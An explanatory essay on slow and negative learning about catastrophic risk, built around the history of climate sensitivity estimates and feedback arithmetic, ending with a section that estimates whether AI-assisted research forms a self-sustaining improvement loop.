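# Slow and negative learning about catastrophic risk, and what it suggests about AI

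## What it means to learn slowly, or wrongly, about a catastrophic risk

In decision theory, people learn when they receive information that changes the probabilities they assign to possible states of the world. Learning matters a great deal when one of those states is a catastrophe (an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years) or an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers). Precautions against such events cost money now, and the danger may turn out to be small, so a common proposal is to wait for better evidence.

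Whether it is wise to wait for evidence depends on how soon the evidence arrives and how reliable it is. Suppose, for illustration, that a hazard has a one-in-ten chance of being real, a real hazard causes a loss of 100, and a precaution costing 2 prevents the loss entirely. Acting now costs 2, and never acting costs 10 on average. Waiting for a perfect test, and paying for the precaution only if the result is positive, costs 0.2 on average. But if there is a one-in-five chance that a real hazard strikes before the result arrives, the average cost of waiting rises to 2.16, and acting now is cheaper. Poor evidence has the same effect even without a delay. If a prompt test misses one real hazard in five, people who trust the result also pay 2.16 on average.

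### What the prospect of learning justifies today

Economists have studied a narrower version of this question, mostly for climate policy. They ask whether expecting to know more later justifies doing less today. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, considered a government that chooses one emissions level now and another later. He compared the case where all uncertainty about damages disappears before the later choice with the case where none of it does. Webster showed that the prospect of learning changes the best choice today only if today's choice alters the marginal costs or damages (the cost or harm of one more unit of emissions) of the later one.

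Where the link exists, it can favour either cutting emissions now or waiting. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, so a government that later discovers severe harm cannot take back what it emitted, which is a reason to cut now. But money spent on long-lived equipment for cutting emissions is hard to recover if the harm turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. When Webster ran a large model of the climate and the economy, the best current emissions policy was the same with and without later learning, though he cautioned that most such models leave out links that could be important.

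*Learning and climate change* (O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the research and reported a clear consensus that the prospect of learning does not support postponing emissions cuts. That finding is about greenhouse gases and should not be treated as a general law. Even within climate economics, *Climate change, mitigation and adaptation with uncertainty and learning* found that expected learning was more likely to favour less action now when the usual model was extended to let society adapt to warming as well as limit it.

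Governments can also learn by changing policy instead of waiting, as van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012) argue in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*. They give acid rain as a precedent. In the 1960s more and more Norwegian streams and lakes turned acidic, and scientists disagreed about whether people were responsible. Governments cut sulphur emissions drastically anyway. After some years the acidity fell, which left little doubt about the cause. A large increase in emissions might have been just as informative, but a government can reverse a cut more easily than it can remove a pollutant already released. The argument applies only to hazards that respond visibly to the precaution, and soon enough for the evidence to be useful.

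### Prior, posterior and the arithmetic of slow learning

Bayesian updating is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. A person starts with a prior, the probabilities held before seeing a piece of evidence. They multiply the prior probability of each possible answer by how probable the evidence would be if that answer were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. This gives the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence. If the imperfect test described earlier gives no false alarms, a negative result lowers the chance that the hazard is real from 10% to about 2.2%. The expected loss is then 2.2, still a little more than the price of the precaution, so the test is too weak to change what a careful person should do.

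Most scientific questions concern a quantity and not a yes or no, and the prior is then a spread of values. Suppose the prior has its centre at the truth and a standard deviation of 1 (the standard deviation measures the typical distance from the centre). Each observation carries random noise with a standard deviation of 3. When both spreads follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, updating reduces to addition. Define precision as 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. The prior then has a precision of 1, each observation adds 1/9, and after *n* observations

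posterior standard deviation = 1 / √(1 + *n*/9).

This falls to 0.71 after 9 observations, 0.5 after 27, and 0.25 after 135. At one observation a year, the first halving takes 27 years and the second takes another 108.

This is slow learning, in which evidence accumulates but the range of credible answers narrows little over decades. The best-known case is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, whose likely range barely narrowed in forty years. Fast learning requires an observation that clearly distinguishes between the answers. In the example, one observation with noise of 0.3 would narrow the range about as much as 99 observations with noise of 3, so a better instrument can help more than a century of observations with the old one.

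Partial learning rules out the worst values of a quantity but leaves its exact value uncertain. That may be enough to decide on precautions, since the worst values are often what justified the expense.

In all of these cases, beliefs at least move in the right direction. In 2008 Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster called the opposite case negative learning, in which new technical information leads scientific beliefs to diverge over time from what later proves to be the right answer. They drew on ozone depletion, the West Antarctic ice sheet, and projections of population and energy use, and simulated the effect for climate policy. According to the *Electronic Supplementary Material* to their paper, the right answer doesn't have to be the last word. It can be functionally true, as Newtonian physics is over a certain range of application.

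Negative learning is different from a loss of confidence. Hannart, Ghil and colleagues (2013), in *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty*, show that better knowledge can widen uncertainty, which they call disconcerting learning. In their conclusions, which Curry (2013) reprints in *Uncertain future of climate uncertainty*, they say that negative learning increases the bias of a belief, while disconcerting learning increases its spread. Typically, the spread widens after a surprising but inconclusive finding. Suppose new data lower someone's confidence that a hazard is harmless from 95% to 60%. That person is now much less certain but, if the hazard is real, closer to the truth. The width of a published range is therefore a poor measure of progress.

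### When every observation shares an error

The slow-learning calculation assumed that the errors in the observations are independent and cancel out on average. Suppose instead that every observation has the same hidden bias, reading one unit too high, and the observer updates as before. The posterior standard deviation shrinks exactly as it did, because it depends only on the number of observations and the noise the observer assumes. But the estimate drifts from the truth by an average of (*n*/9) / (1 + *n*/9).

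| Observations | Average error of the estimate | Standard deviation the observer reports | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.7 |
| 27 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 99 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 3.2 |

The observer began with a vague belief centred on the right answer. After 27 observations, the estimate is off by 0.75 and the truth still lies inside the usual 95% range. After 99, that range runs from about 0.35 to 1.48 and excludes the truth. The observer has become more confident and more wrong without making any mistake in the calculation. The scatter of the data does not reveal the problem, because a shift common to every reading leaves the scatter unchanged. More data of the same kind will make things worse, but a measurement by another method, with different flaws, would help.

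Such shared errors occur even in very careful work. Albert Michelson recorded 100 measurements of the speed of light in 1879, and all but two lie above the modern value for the speed in air, according to *Michelson, the Master of Light, and his data*. Averaging the measurements removes the scatter but not the offset. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) reviewed the historical record for the fundamental constants and found that physicists had consistently reported uncertainties smaller than their actual errors. Laboratories can measure these constants repeatedly, so there is little reason to expect better calibration for a hazard that nobody can study in a laboratory.

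### Structural error

A constant offset is about the simplest flaw possible, and an observer who found it could subtract it. Structural error is harder to correct. The model people use to interpret the evidence lacks an important process, and adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers estimated from the data) cannot make up for the omission. The *Electronic Supplementary Material* cites the attempts of astronomers before Copernicus to fix Ptolemy's errant model of planetary motion as a classic case.

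Updating fails to expose such a model because Bayes' rule divides all belief among the candidates on the list and gives none to anything missing from it. As Autzen notes, a model with a prior probability of zero stays at zero under any amount of updating. In *Updating and Testing Beliefs*, Kriegler (2007) uses the term "closed world assumption" for treating the list as complete, and shows its possible effects in a small experiment.

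Kriegler generated artificial data in which each value depended on the previous two values, plus random noise. He then used the data to update beliefs over a set of simpler models, which left out the dependence on the earlier of the two. He repeated this for several strengths of the missing dependence, using 200 series of 5,000 observations each. When the missing dependence was weak, beliefs settled on a good approximation. When it was strong and negative, they converged on the wrong region with very high confidence, even though the set contained a model with the right long-run spread of values.

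The forecast was worse than one would expect from the error in the parameter. The real process varied much more than the prior implied, so the data should have widened the forecast. Updating narrowed it instead, and the final forecast badly underestimated the chance of extreme values, which are what matter for a catastrophe. Kriegler adds that no amount of further data would have corrected this.

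His remedy is to reserve some probability, perhaps 5%, for models nobody has thought of yet, and to let that reserve grow when all the known models fit the data badly. Its growth signals that something is missing but does not identify what. The reserve also would not grow in the example of the hidden bias, because there the wrong answer fits the observations well.

Some recent work suggests that convergence on a wrong answer is less inevitable than it appears from Kriegler's experiment. When a model is misspecified, estimates settle on what statisticians call a "pseudo-true" value, the best fit the model allows, which may be far from the quantity anyone cares about. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, studied when a Bayesian's beliefs would concentrate on that value in one class of estimation problem, and found that small changes in the prior are enough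 to disrupt the convergence. An observer who seriously allows from the start for a wrong model may therefore avoid settling on the wrong answer. Real people may not do this, however. When participants in experiments by Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, judged between competing explanations of the data, they most commonly gave full weight to whichever fitted best. Biases in how they weighted the explanations often made them more certain regardless of the data.

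### Why past cases cannot be counted

For many risks, none of this matters much, because people can estimate the risk by counting past events. Insurers can price fire insurance from past claims without a correct theory of house fires. There is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened, and there could never be one for an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be left to record it.

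A record without failures is also weak evidence of safety, as the space shuttle showed. Before Challenger exploded on the shuttle's twenty-fifth mission, NASA's official estimate was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, as Plous recounts in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. If the true risk had been 1 in 25 per launch, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38%. NASA would have needed about 300,000 launches without a failure to support its estimate from the flight record alone. The estimate must therefore have rested on engineering judgement or a model of the vehicle, which left it open to structural error.

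The same holds for any catastrophe without precedent. The evidence has to come from precursors, components and models, and people need a theory to connect it to the event. For AI, developers and governments expect uncertainty to shrink partly through dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a system can do something that could cause severe harm. They also look to interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

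## Climate sensitivity from 1979 to today: how the range changed

Scientists cannot yet measure climate sensitivity directly, because carbon dioxide has not stayed at double its former level long enough for the climate to settle, so they infer it from models and partial evidence. They have published a range for it since 1979, so we can check how much they have learned.

*Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979), a report for the US National Academy of Sciences, put climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, kept that range in its first three reports, starting in 1990. It raised the lower bound to 2 °C in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) and returned it to 1.5 °C in the fifth report, in 2013. The range narrowed substantially only when *An Assessment of Earth's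 Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined several kinds of evidence. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) then narrowed the IPCC's own range.

| Year | Body | Range (°C) | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney's study group | 1.5–4.5 | None |
| 1990 | IPCC, first report | 1.5–4.5 | None |
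| 1995 | IPCC, second report | 1.5–4.5 | None |
| 2001 | IPCC, third report | 1.5–4.5 | "Likely", in the everyday sense |
| 2007 | IPCC, fourth report | 2–4.5 | Likely (at least 66%) |
| 2013 | IPCC, fifth report | 1.5–4.5 | Likely (at least 66%) |
| 2020 | Sherwood and colleagues | 2.6–3.9 | 66% |
| 2021 | IPCC, sixth report | 2.5–4 | Likely (at least 66%) |
| 2021 | IPCC, sixth report | 2–5 | Very likely (at least 90%) |

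### Where the 1979 range came from

The group's reasoning was less tidy than the short version of the story, in which one model gave 2 °C, another gave 4 °C, and Charney added half a degree at each end. Its nine members met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and compared five simulations, only one of which had been published. Three came from Syukuro Manabe's laboratory and gave about 3, 3 and 2 °C. The other two came from James Hansen's and gave 3.5 and 3.9 °C.

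Charney and colleagues thought Hansen's model carried water vapour and cloud too high into the atmosphere, which exaggerated the warming, and that Manabe's probably erred the other way. They made a similar judgement about snow and ice. So they took 2 °C, Manabe's lowest result, as a lower bound and 3.5 °C, from the more realistic of Hansen's runs, as an upper bound. They called these "at best informed guesses". They then subtracted only 0.5 °C at the bottom, because they had found no sign of a strong process that would counteract the warming, and added 1 °C at the top, because the effects of high clouds were so uncertain.

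The group also expected the oceans to delay the warming by decades, so a clear warning might come only after serious climate change had become inevitable. Verner Suomi concluded in his foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

### What "likely" means

The IPCC now uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" to mean at least 90%, according to the scale in Carbon Brief's *How the AR6 WG1 summary for policymakers compares to its predecessor*. The true value therefore had up to a one-in-three chance of lying outside the 2013 range. In 2007 the IPCC added a footnote explaining that its 2001 report had called the range "likely" only in a general sense, without a calibrated probability.

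Charney's group gave 3 °C as the most probable value, with a "probable error" of 1.5 °C. In older statistical usage, a probable error defines a range with a 50% chance of containing the true value. The group probably did not mean anything so exact, and Sherwood and colleagues point out that it did not try to quantify the probability.

Depending on the missing probability for the 1979 range, the same two numbers in the table could reflect modest progress or a large loss of confidence. If beliefs in 1979 and 2013 both followed a normal distribution centred on 3 °C, the 2013 range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with its 66% probability, implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 °C. If the 1979 range had a probability of 50%, its standard deviation was 2.2 °C, and uncertainty fell by almost 30%. If it had a probability of 90%, the standard deviation was 0.9 °C, and uncertainty rose by about 70%.

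### What scientists learned while the range stayed the same

Climate scientists learned a lot about how the climate works, but for a long time little of it changed the range. The average sensitivity of the models behind the IPCC's reports was 3.8 °C in 1995, 3.5 °C in 2001 and 3.3 °C in 2007. The standard deviation across models was 0.78, 0.92 and 0.69 °C in those years. The IPCC noted in 2007 that the spread had stayed fairly stable even though, after substantial development, the models simulated the large-scale climate much better.

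Part of the reason is that the improvements did not address the main source of uncertainty. By 2007 scientists had become more confident about water vapour, which increases as the air warms and traps more heat. They had also confirmed that clouds, particularly low ones, caused most of the disagreement between models, but they had not resolved it. Nearly thirty years earlier, Charney's group had called clouds one of the weakest links in the models and complained that no cloud observations were detailed enough to test the models properly.

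In 1979 the range was based on a handful of simulations and the judgement of nine people. By 2007 researchers could also draw on recorded warming, the response to volcanic eruptions and the climate of the last ice age. Most of this evidence made a sensitivity below 1.5 °C very unlikely, and the IPCC raised its lower bound to 2 °C. It kept the upper bound at 4.5 °C because researchers who accounted for all the important uncertainties still could not rule out higher values.

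The reversal of 2013 shows how additional evidence can mislead. One way to estimate sensitivity is from the warming since the nineteenth century. Researchers take the extra heating caused by human activity, subtract the heat that the planet is still absorbing, and ask how much warming the remainder has produced. Using central figures from the 2021 assessment, this gives

3.93 × 1.29 / (2.72 − 0.79) ≈ 2.6 °C,

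where 3.93 is the heating from doubled carbon dioxide in watts per square metre, 1.29 is the warming so far in °C, 2.72 is the heating to date and 0.79 is the recent energy imbalance. The heating to date is poorly known, mainly because aerosols (fine particles, many of them pollution) cool the planet by an uncertain amount. Replacing 2.72 with the ends of its range, 1.96 and 3.48, moves the answer to 4.3 or 1.9 °C.

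A more serious problem than that known uncertainty was the assumption that each degree of future warming will cause the same response as each degree so far. The response depends partly on where the warming occurs, because clouds react differently over different parts of the ocean. Climate scientists call this the pattern effect. Forster and colleagues expect the pattern to change over the coming decades in a way that amplifies warming, and concluded that sensitivity is higher than the IPCC inferred in 2013 from recorded warming. Recorded warming still supports a firm lower limit but, contrary to what the IPCC reported in 2013, no longer supports an upper one on its own.

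This was a structural error that more thermometer readings could not have exposed. In 2013 the IPCC put values between 1.5 and 2 °C back inside its likely range, and in 2021 it judged them very unlikely. If the 2021 judgement is right, the 2013 change was a small case of negative learning about the lower end of the range.

### How Sherwood and colleagues narrowed it

The 2020 study began with a 2015 workshop and had 25 authors. They first chose a precise definition of sensitivity, because earlier studies had often used different or vague ones and so appeared to disagree more than they did. They defined it as the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide once the planet stops gaining heat, extrapolated from the climate's behaviour in the 150 years after a hypothetical quadrupling. This definition largely leaves out very slow changes, especially in the ice sheets.

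They then assembled three lines of evidence. Satellite observations and detailed models show how individual processes, such as cloud changes, respond to warming, and adding up these responses gives one estimate of sensitivity. Recorded warming since the nineteenth century gives another. Past climates, especially the Last Glacial Maximum (the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago), give a third.

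Sherwood and colleagues combined the three lines of evidence by Bayesian updating, which is powerful here because the lines are independent. Suppose each line is four times as probable if sensitivity is 3 °C as it is if sensitivity is 1.5 °C. Three independent lines together favour 3 °C by 64 to 1, whereas three lines that repeat the same information favour it by only 4 to 1.

A sensitivity below 2 °C is hard to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence, which is why the study moved the lower end of the range so far. The case against high values is narrower and depends most on the Last Glacial Maximum, because a sensitivity above 4.5 °C implies a colder ice age than the geological evidence indicates. The other lines make high values relatively unlikely only when combined.

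The IPCC's 2021 assessment shows the same imbalance. It added a fourth line of evidence, emergent constraints, which use relationships found across many climate models to infer sensitivity from something observable, such as recent warming.

| Evidence in the 2021 assessment | Likely (°C) | Very likely (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of processes | 2.5–5.1 | 2.1–7.7 |
| Recorded warming | above 2.2 | above 1.8 |
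| Past climates | below 4.5 | above 1.5 |
| Emergent constraints | none given | 1.5–5 |
| Combined | 2.5–4 | 2–5 |

The main calculation by Sherwood and colleagues gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C, less than half the width of the IPCC's 2013 range. They then tried other priors, allowed for evidence being less independent than it appeared, and dropped an entire line of evidence. The 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C in all these tests. Charney's upper bound was also 4.5 °C, so under this more cautious reading, the range has narrowed only at the lower end since 1979. The 5–95% range was 2.3 to 4.7 °C in the main calculation, but its upper end reached 5.7 °C in the tests.

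Even so, the narrowing was a real achievement and potentially valuable. Sherwood and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate by Hope that halving the uncertainty would save $10 trillion on average if governments responded optimally. Much of the narrowing came from research on clouds. Between the 2013 and 2021 reports, satellite data and finer simulations cut the uncertainty about clouds' overall effect by about half, and scientists now have strong evidence that low clouds over the subtropical oceans amplify warming.

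However, the 2021 range is only partly an independent confirmation. Four of the chapter's principal authors had also worked on the 2020 study, and they used its calculations to support the upper limit of 5 °C. They set the likely range by judgement, placing each bound about halfway between the best estimate of 3 °C and the corresponding very likely bound. Both assessments also use climate models to interpret every line of evidence, so an error in the models could affect several lines at once. Forster and colleagues considered it improbable that all the lines were biased together, and they did not widen the combined range to allow for unknown problems. Including a reserve for missing models, as Kriegler did, would have been more cautious.

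Earlier IPCC assessments counted the sensitivities of climate models as direct evidence. The 2021 assessment did not, mainly because the models already contributed to the other lines of evidence. The newest models also had a higher average sensitivity and a wider spread than earlier ones. In some of them, the high values appeared after modellers tried to make clouds outside the tropics match satellite observations better, so treating one process more realistically does not always bring models closer to agreement on sensitivity.

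### Has the narrowing held?

The lower end has held up better than the upper end. In 2025 Myhre and colleagues compared climate models with satellite measurements of Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it emits to space. Both have increased since 2001, and models with a sensitivity below 2.5 °C had trouble reproducing both trends. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025), a summary from the Oslo climate research institute CICERO, presents this as evidence against low-sensitivity models.

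The satellite record has been harder to interpret at the upper end of the range. *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) found that models in the middle of the range best matched the size of the imbalance. According to the blogger justdean in *Climate Sensitivity*, the study used several simulations from each model, while Myhre and colleagues had used one. Using several simulations reduces the risk of mistaking a model's random fluctuations for its response to greenhouse gases.

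Hansen, whose model supplied Charney's upper bound, and his co-authors argue that sensitivity is well above the IPCC's best estimate, partly based on the ice-age record. Cooper and colleagues (2024) used the same record but corrected for the pattern effect, which Hansen did not, and arrived at 2.1 to 4.1 °C, as justdean reports. The correction is a good reason to prefer their figure. An estimate of this kind has also been too high before. Forster and colleagues describe an earlier study of past ice ages that found a very large sensitivity, which turned out to be an overestimate because the study had not accounted for slow changes in the ice sheets and in Earth's orbit.

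Recent temperatures have reopened the question of how sensitive the climate is. Earth's energy imbalance has reached a record high, according to PIK's *Earth's heat imbalance reaches record high as human-caused warming hits 1.37°C* (2026), and Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* puts the rate of warming at a record 0.27 °C per decade. Faster warming does not by itself imply higher sensitivity, because aerosol pollution, which has a cooling effect, has been falling.

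Researchers disagree about what these years show. They mostly estimate the transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide doubles after rising by 1% a year, and is smaller than the eventual warming. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues included the record warmth of 2023 and 2024 and still obtained about 1.8 °C, the IPCC's best estimate in 2021 (*Emergent Constraints on Climate Sensitivity and Recent Record-Breaking Warm Years*). *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, a manuscript submitted to *Earth's Future*, finds support for higher values in the trends from 2001 to 2024 and concludes that high-sensitivity models are becoming harder to exclude.

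Neither result settles the upper limit of climate sensitivity, because models with similar warming at the time CO2 doubles can differ in how much more warming follows. In 2021 the IPCC had high confidence in its best estimate and lower bounds but only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5 °C, and it said that higher values remained possible.

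## Why feedback makes the worst outcomes hard to rule out

An upper limit on warming is hard to set, partly because warming causes changes that produce more warming. When this feedback is strong, a small error in estimating its strength leads to a large error in the predicted final temperature.

### The gain formula

If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. But warming also increases water vapour and shrinks the ice and snow that reflect sunlight, and both changes cause more warming. *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* (Hausfather, 2018) describes water vapour as the largest of these feedbacks. Clouds can increase or reduce the warming, because low clouds reflect sunlight while high ones trap heat.

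Suppose every degree of warming causes changes that add another 0.65 °C. The first 1.2 °C adds 0.78 °C, which adds 0.51 °C, which adds 0.33 °C, and so on. Write *f* for the feedback factor, the share of the response that feeds back to amplify it, and *T* for the total warming. Then

*T* = 1.2 + 1.2*f* + 1.2*f*² + …

Everything after the first term equals *f* times the whole sum, so *T* = 1.2 + *fT*, and therefore

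*T* = 1.2 / (1 − *f*).

With *f* at 0.65, the total warming is 3.4 °C. If *f* reached 1, each round of warming would be as large as the one before, and the total would grow without limit.

The feedback factors of separate processes add up, but the warming each process causes depends on how strong the others are. In one comparison of climate models, the factor was 0.31 for water vapour and a related change in how temperature falls with height, 0.22 for clouds, and 0.09 for ice and snow. Clouds would raise the warming from 1.2 to 1.5 °C if they were the only feedback, but they raise it from 2.0 to 3.2 °C when added to the other two. An error about clouds therefore changes the estimated warming much more because the other feedbacks are strong.

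### How a symmetric error becomes a lopsided one

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, used this formula to explain why so many studies had found a small chance of very large warming. They assumed that errors in *f* follow a normal distribution. In their main illustration, *f* has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, values typical of comparisons between climate models. Under the formula, equal increases in *f* produce very unequal increases in warming.

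| Distance from the mean | *f* | Warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| 1 below | 0.52 | 2.5 |
| At the mean | 0.65 | 3.4 |
| 1 above | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| 2 above | 0.91 | 13.3 |

The full distribution follows from a change of variable. If *p* is the probability density of *f*, the density of warming is

*h*(*T*) = (1.2 / *T*²) × *p*(1 − 1.2/*T*).

As *T* grows, *p* approaches its value at *f* = 1, leaving only the factor of 1/*T*² to vary. At high enough *T*, doubling *T* only about halves the probability of exceeding it. This is a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. It doesn't require a chaotic climate or an unusual distribution for *f*. The most probable warming here is 2.8 °C, but there is a 6% chance of more than 8 °C.

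Roe and Baker fitted their formula to published distributions that researchers had obtained by very different methods, and it matched most of them well. They concluded that the skew is an inevitable result of strong positive feedback. The normal distribution overstates the extreme end, though, because it always gives some probability to *f* above 1. That would mean a runaway climate, which they regard as unphysical. This probability is only about 0.4% at a standard deviation of 0.13, but it is 12% at 0.30.

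### Would better measurements help?

Roe and Baker also claimed, more controversially, that foreseeable improvements in understanding the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of sensitivity. But by their own formula, halving the standard deviation of *f* to 0.065 narrows the range considerably. The one-standard-deviation range shrinks from 2.5–5.5 °C to 2.9–4.2 °C, and the upper end of the 95% range falls from 12.6 to 5.4 °C.

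They were referring to the probability of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C, just outside the IPCC's range. The table gives that probability for several standard deviations of *f*, with the mean still at 0.65.

| Standard deviation of *f* | Chance of 4.5–8 °C | Chance above 8 °C | Total above 4.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14% | 25% | 39% |
| 0.20 | 18% | 16% | 34% |
| 0.13 | 20% | 6% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 18% | 2% | 20% |
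| 0.065 | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |

As uncertainty falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the range covered by the published curves, the chance of 4.5–8 °C hardly changes. Better knowledge shifts some probability from this band to lower temperatures, but probability from above 8 °C replaces it. Once little remains above 8 °C, the probability of the band falls too. The claim is therefore right about this band over this range of uncertainty, but wrong as a general statement about the worst outcomes, because their probability falls throughout.

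Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau made a similar objection in 2009. They argued that the pessimistic conclusion came from a peculiar definition of uncertainty and that, by the usual statistical measures of spread, uncertainty about sensitivity shrinks almost in proportion to uncertainty about the feedbacks. Roe and Baker's own approximation for small errors supports this. It multiplies the error in *f* by the square of the gain, 1/(1 − *f*), which is about eight when *f* is 0.65. This multiplier explains why the range is wide, but under the same approximation, halving the error in *f* still halves the error in sensitivity.

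How hard it would be to halve the error depends mostly on clouds. In the model comparison described earlier, the standard deviations were 0.12 for clouds, 0.04 for water vapour and 0.02 for ice and snow. If these errors are independent, their squares add up, and clouds account for nearly all of the total. Scientists could then halve the overall error by cutting the cloud error to about 0.05, even if they learned nothing about the other two, while perfect knowledge of water vapour, ice and snow would barely reduce it.

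The IPCC's 2021 assessment allows a rough check on this argument. The two ranges it drew from physical processes alone are lopsided, but when converted into feedback factors, both become almost symmetric around 0.64, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. That is nearly the distribution Roe and Baker had drawn fourteen years earlier. The match suggests that they were right about the shape. It doesn't show that nothing was learned in between, because the older figure measured only the spread among models, which can share an error. The IPCC's final range was narrower mainly because it also used evidence, particularly from past climates, about the total response rather than each feedback separately. Roe and Baker did not expect the next IPCC range to differ much from the one in 2007, and the 2013 range didn't, though the 2021 range did.

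### When feedbacks change with temperature

In 2010, Zaliapin and Ghil argued that the apparent unpredictability comes from the formula's simplifying assumption that feedback is equally strong at every temperature. In their account, when feedback changes with temperature, as it realistically would, a small push causes an enormous response only near a tipping point, where the climate switches from one stable state to another.

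Roe and Baker answer that the known changes in feedback are too weak to matter much. In 2007 they had made a preliminary estimate covering water vapour and the rate at which a warmer planet radiates heat, and found an effect equivalent to lowering *f* by only 0.01 to 0.02. Removing the skew completely would take changes about 25 times as large. They accepted that several such interactions might together add about 0.1 to the standard deviation of *f*, but expected this to change only the details of the distribution. They added that these interactions would be enormously harder to measure than the basic feedbacks.

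A small calculation suggests that each side is partly right. Suppose *f* falls by 0.005 for each degree of warming, about the size of the effect Roe and Baker estimated. If *f* starts at 0.65, the final warming is 3.3 °C instead of 3.4 °C. If it starts at 1, the warming is 15.5 °C instead of infinite. The infinite warming was an artefact of the straight-line assumption, but the long upper tail remains. If *f* instead rose by 0.005 per degree, the climate would have no stable temperature nearby once the starting value exceeded about 0.85, well below 1. The direction of the change in *f* matters as much as its size, because a fall makes the worst outcomes less likely and a rise makes them more likely.

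### Calling off the search for an upper limit

Allen and Frame suggested in *Call Off the Quest* (2007) that governments could manage without the upper limit, since it is so hard to find. They wanted researchers to stop looking for it and governments to adjust their policies as warming appeared. Their commentary ran in the same issue of *Science* as Roe and Baker's paper.

One argument in their favour is that warming in the coming decades is less uncertain than the eventual total. Hausfather notes that the IPCC's 2013 report gave a likely range of 1 to 2.5 °C for the transient climate response, half as wide as its range for the eventual warming. A government that cares mostly about the next fifty years does not need to know exactly how likely extreme eventual warming is.

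But the same fact makes the strategy riskier, because if moderate and very high sensitivities produce similar warming at first, it will take a long time to tell them apart, and the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime stays in the air. Researchers disagree about how long it would take. Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, found in simulations that observers could reject the highest values long before they pinned down the true one. Adjusting as you go is a reasonable policy if governments start with some precaution and tighten it readily, but being able to adjust later is a poor reason to start with none.

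### AI systems that speed up AI research

A feedback loop may also be developing in AI research. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, so a better system could help produce its successor sooner. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an "intelligence explosion". He left out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last.

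Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include that possibility. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability. Its rate of improvement depends on human researchers, on the efficiency they have already achieved, and on the capability of the AI systems that help them. They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, and multiply the elasticities around a loop to obtain its strength. In a simplified form, the strength of the whole loop is

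*s* = *r* × *e* × *c*.

Here *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. *c* is the amount that score rises as algorithms improve. If the supply of people and computing power stays fixed, progress gradually slows when *s* is below 1 and keeps accelerating when *s* is above 1.

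Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1, because both efficiency and research effort appear to have roughly tripled each year. They put *c* at about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point makes research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure is probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was still in doubt. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that using Claude makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, compounded, which puts *s* at about 0.56. The engineers would have had to report being almost twelve times as productive for *s* to reach the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even four times is very likely an overestimate.

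Other inputs are uncertain too. The paper lists several published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the choice among them changes the answer a good deal.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | *s* if AI doubled research productivity | *s* if AI quadrupled it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination crosses the threshold, and it probably overstates the loop, since research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI, for example, reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which the systems became much more useful. If the last four of the sixteen points alone had doubled productivity, the loop would already be above the threshold. In a note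 from METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

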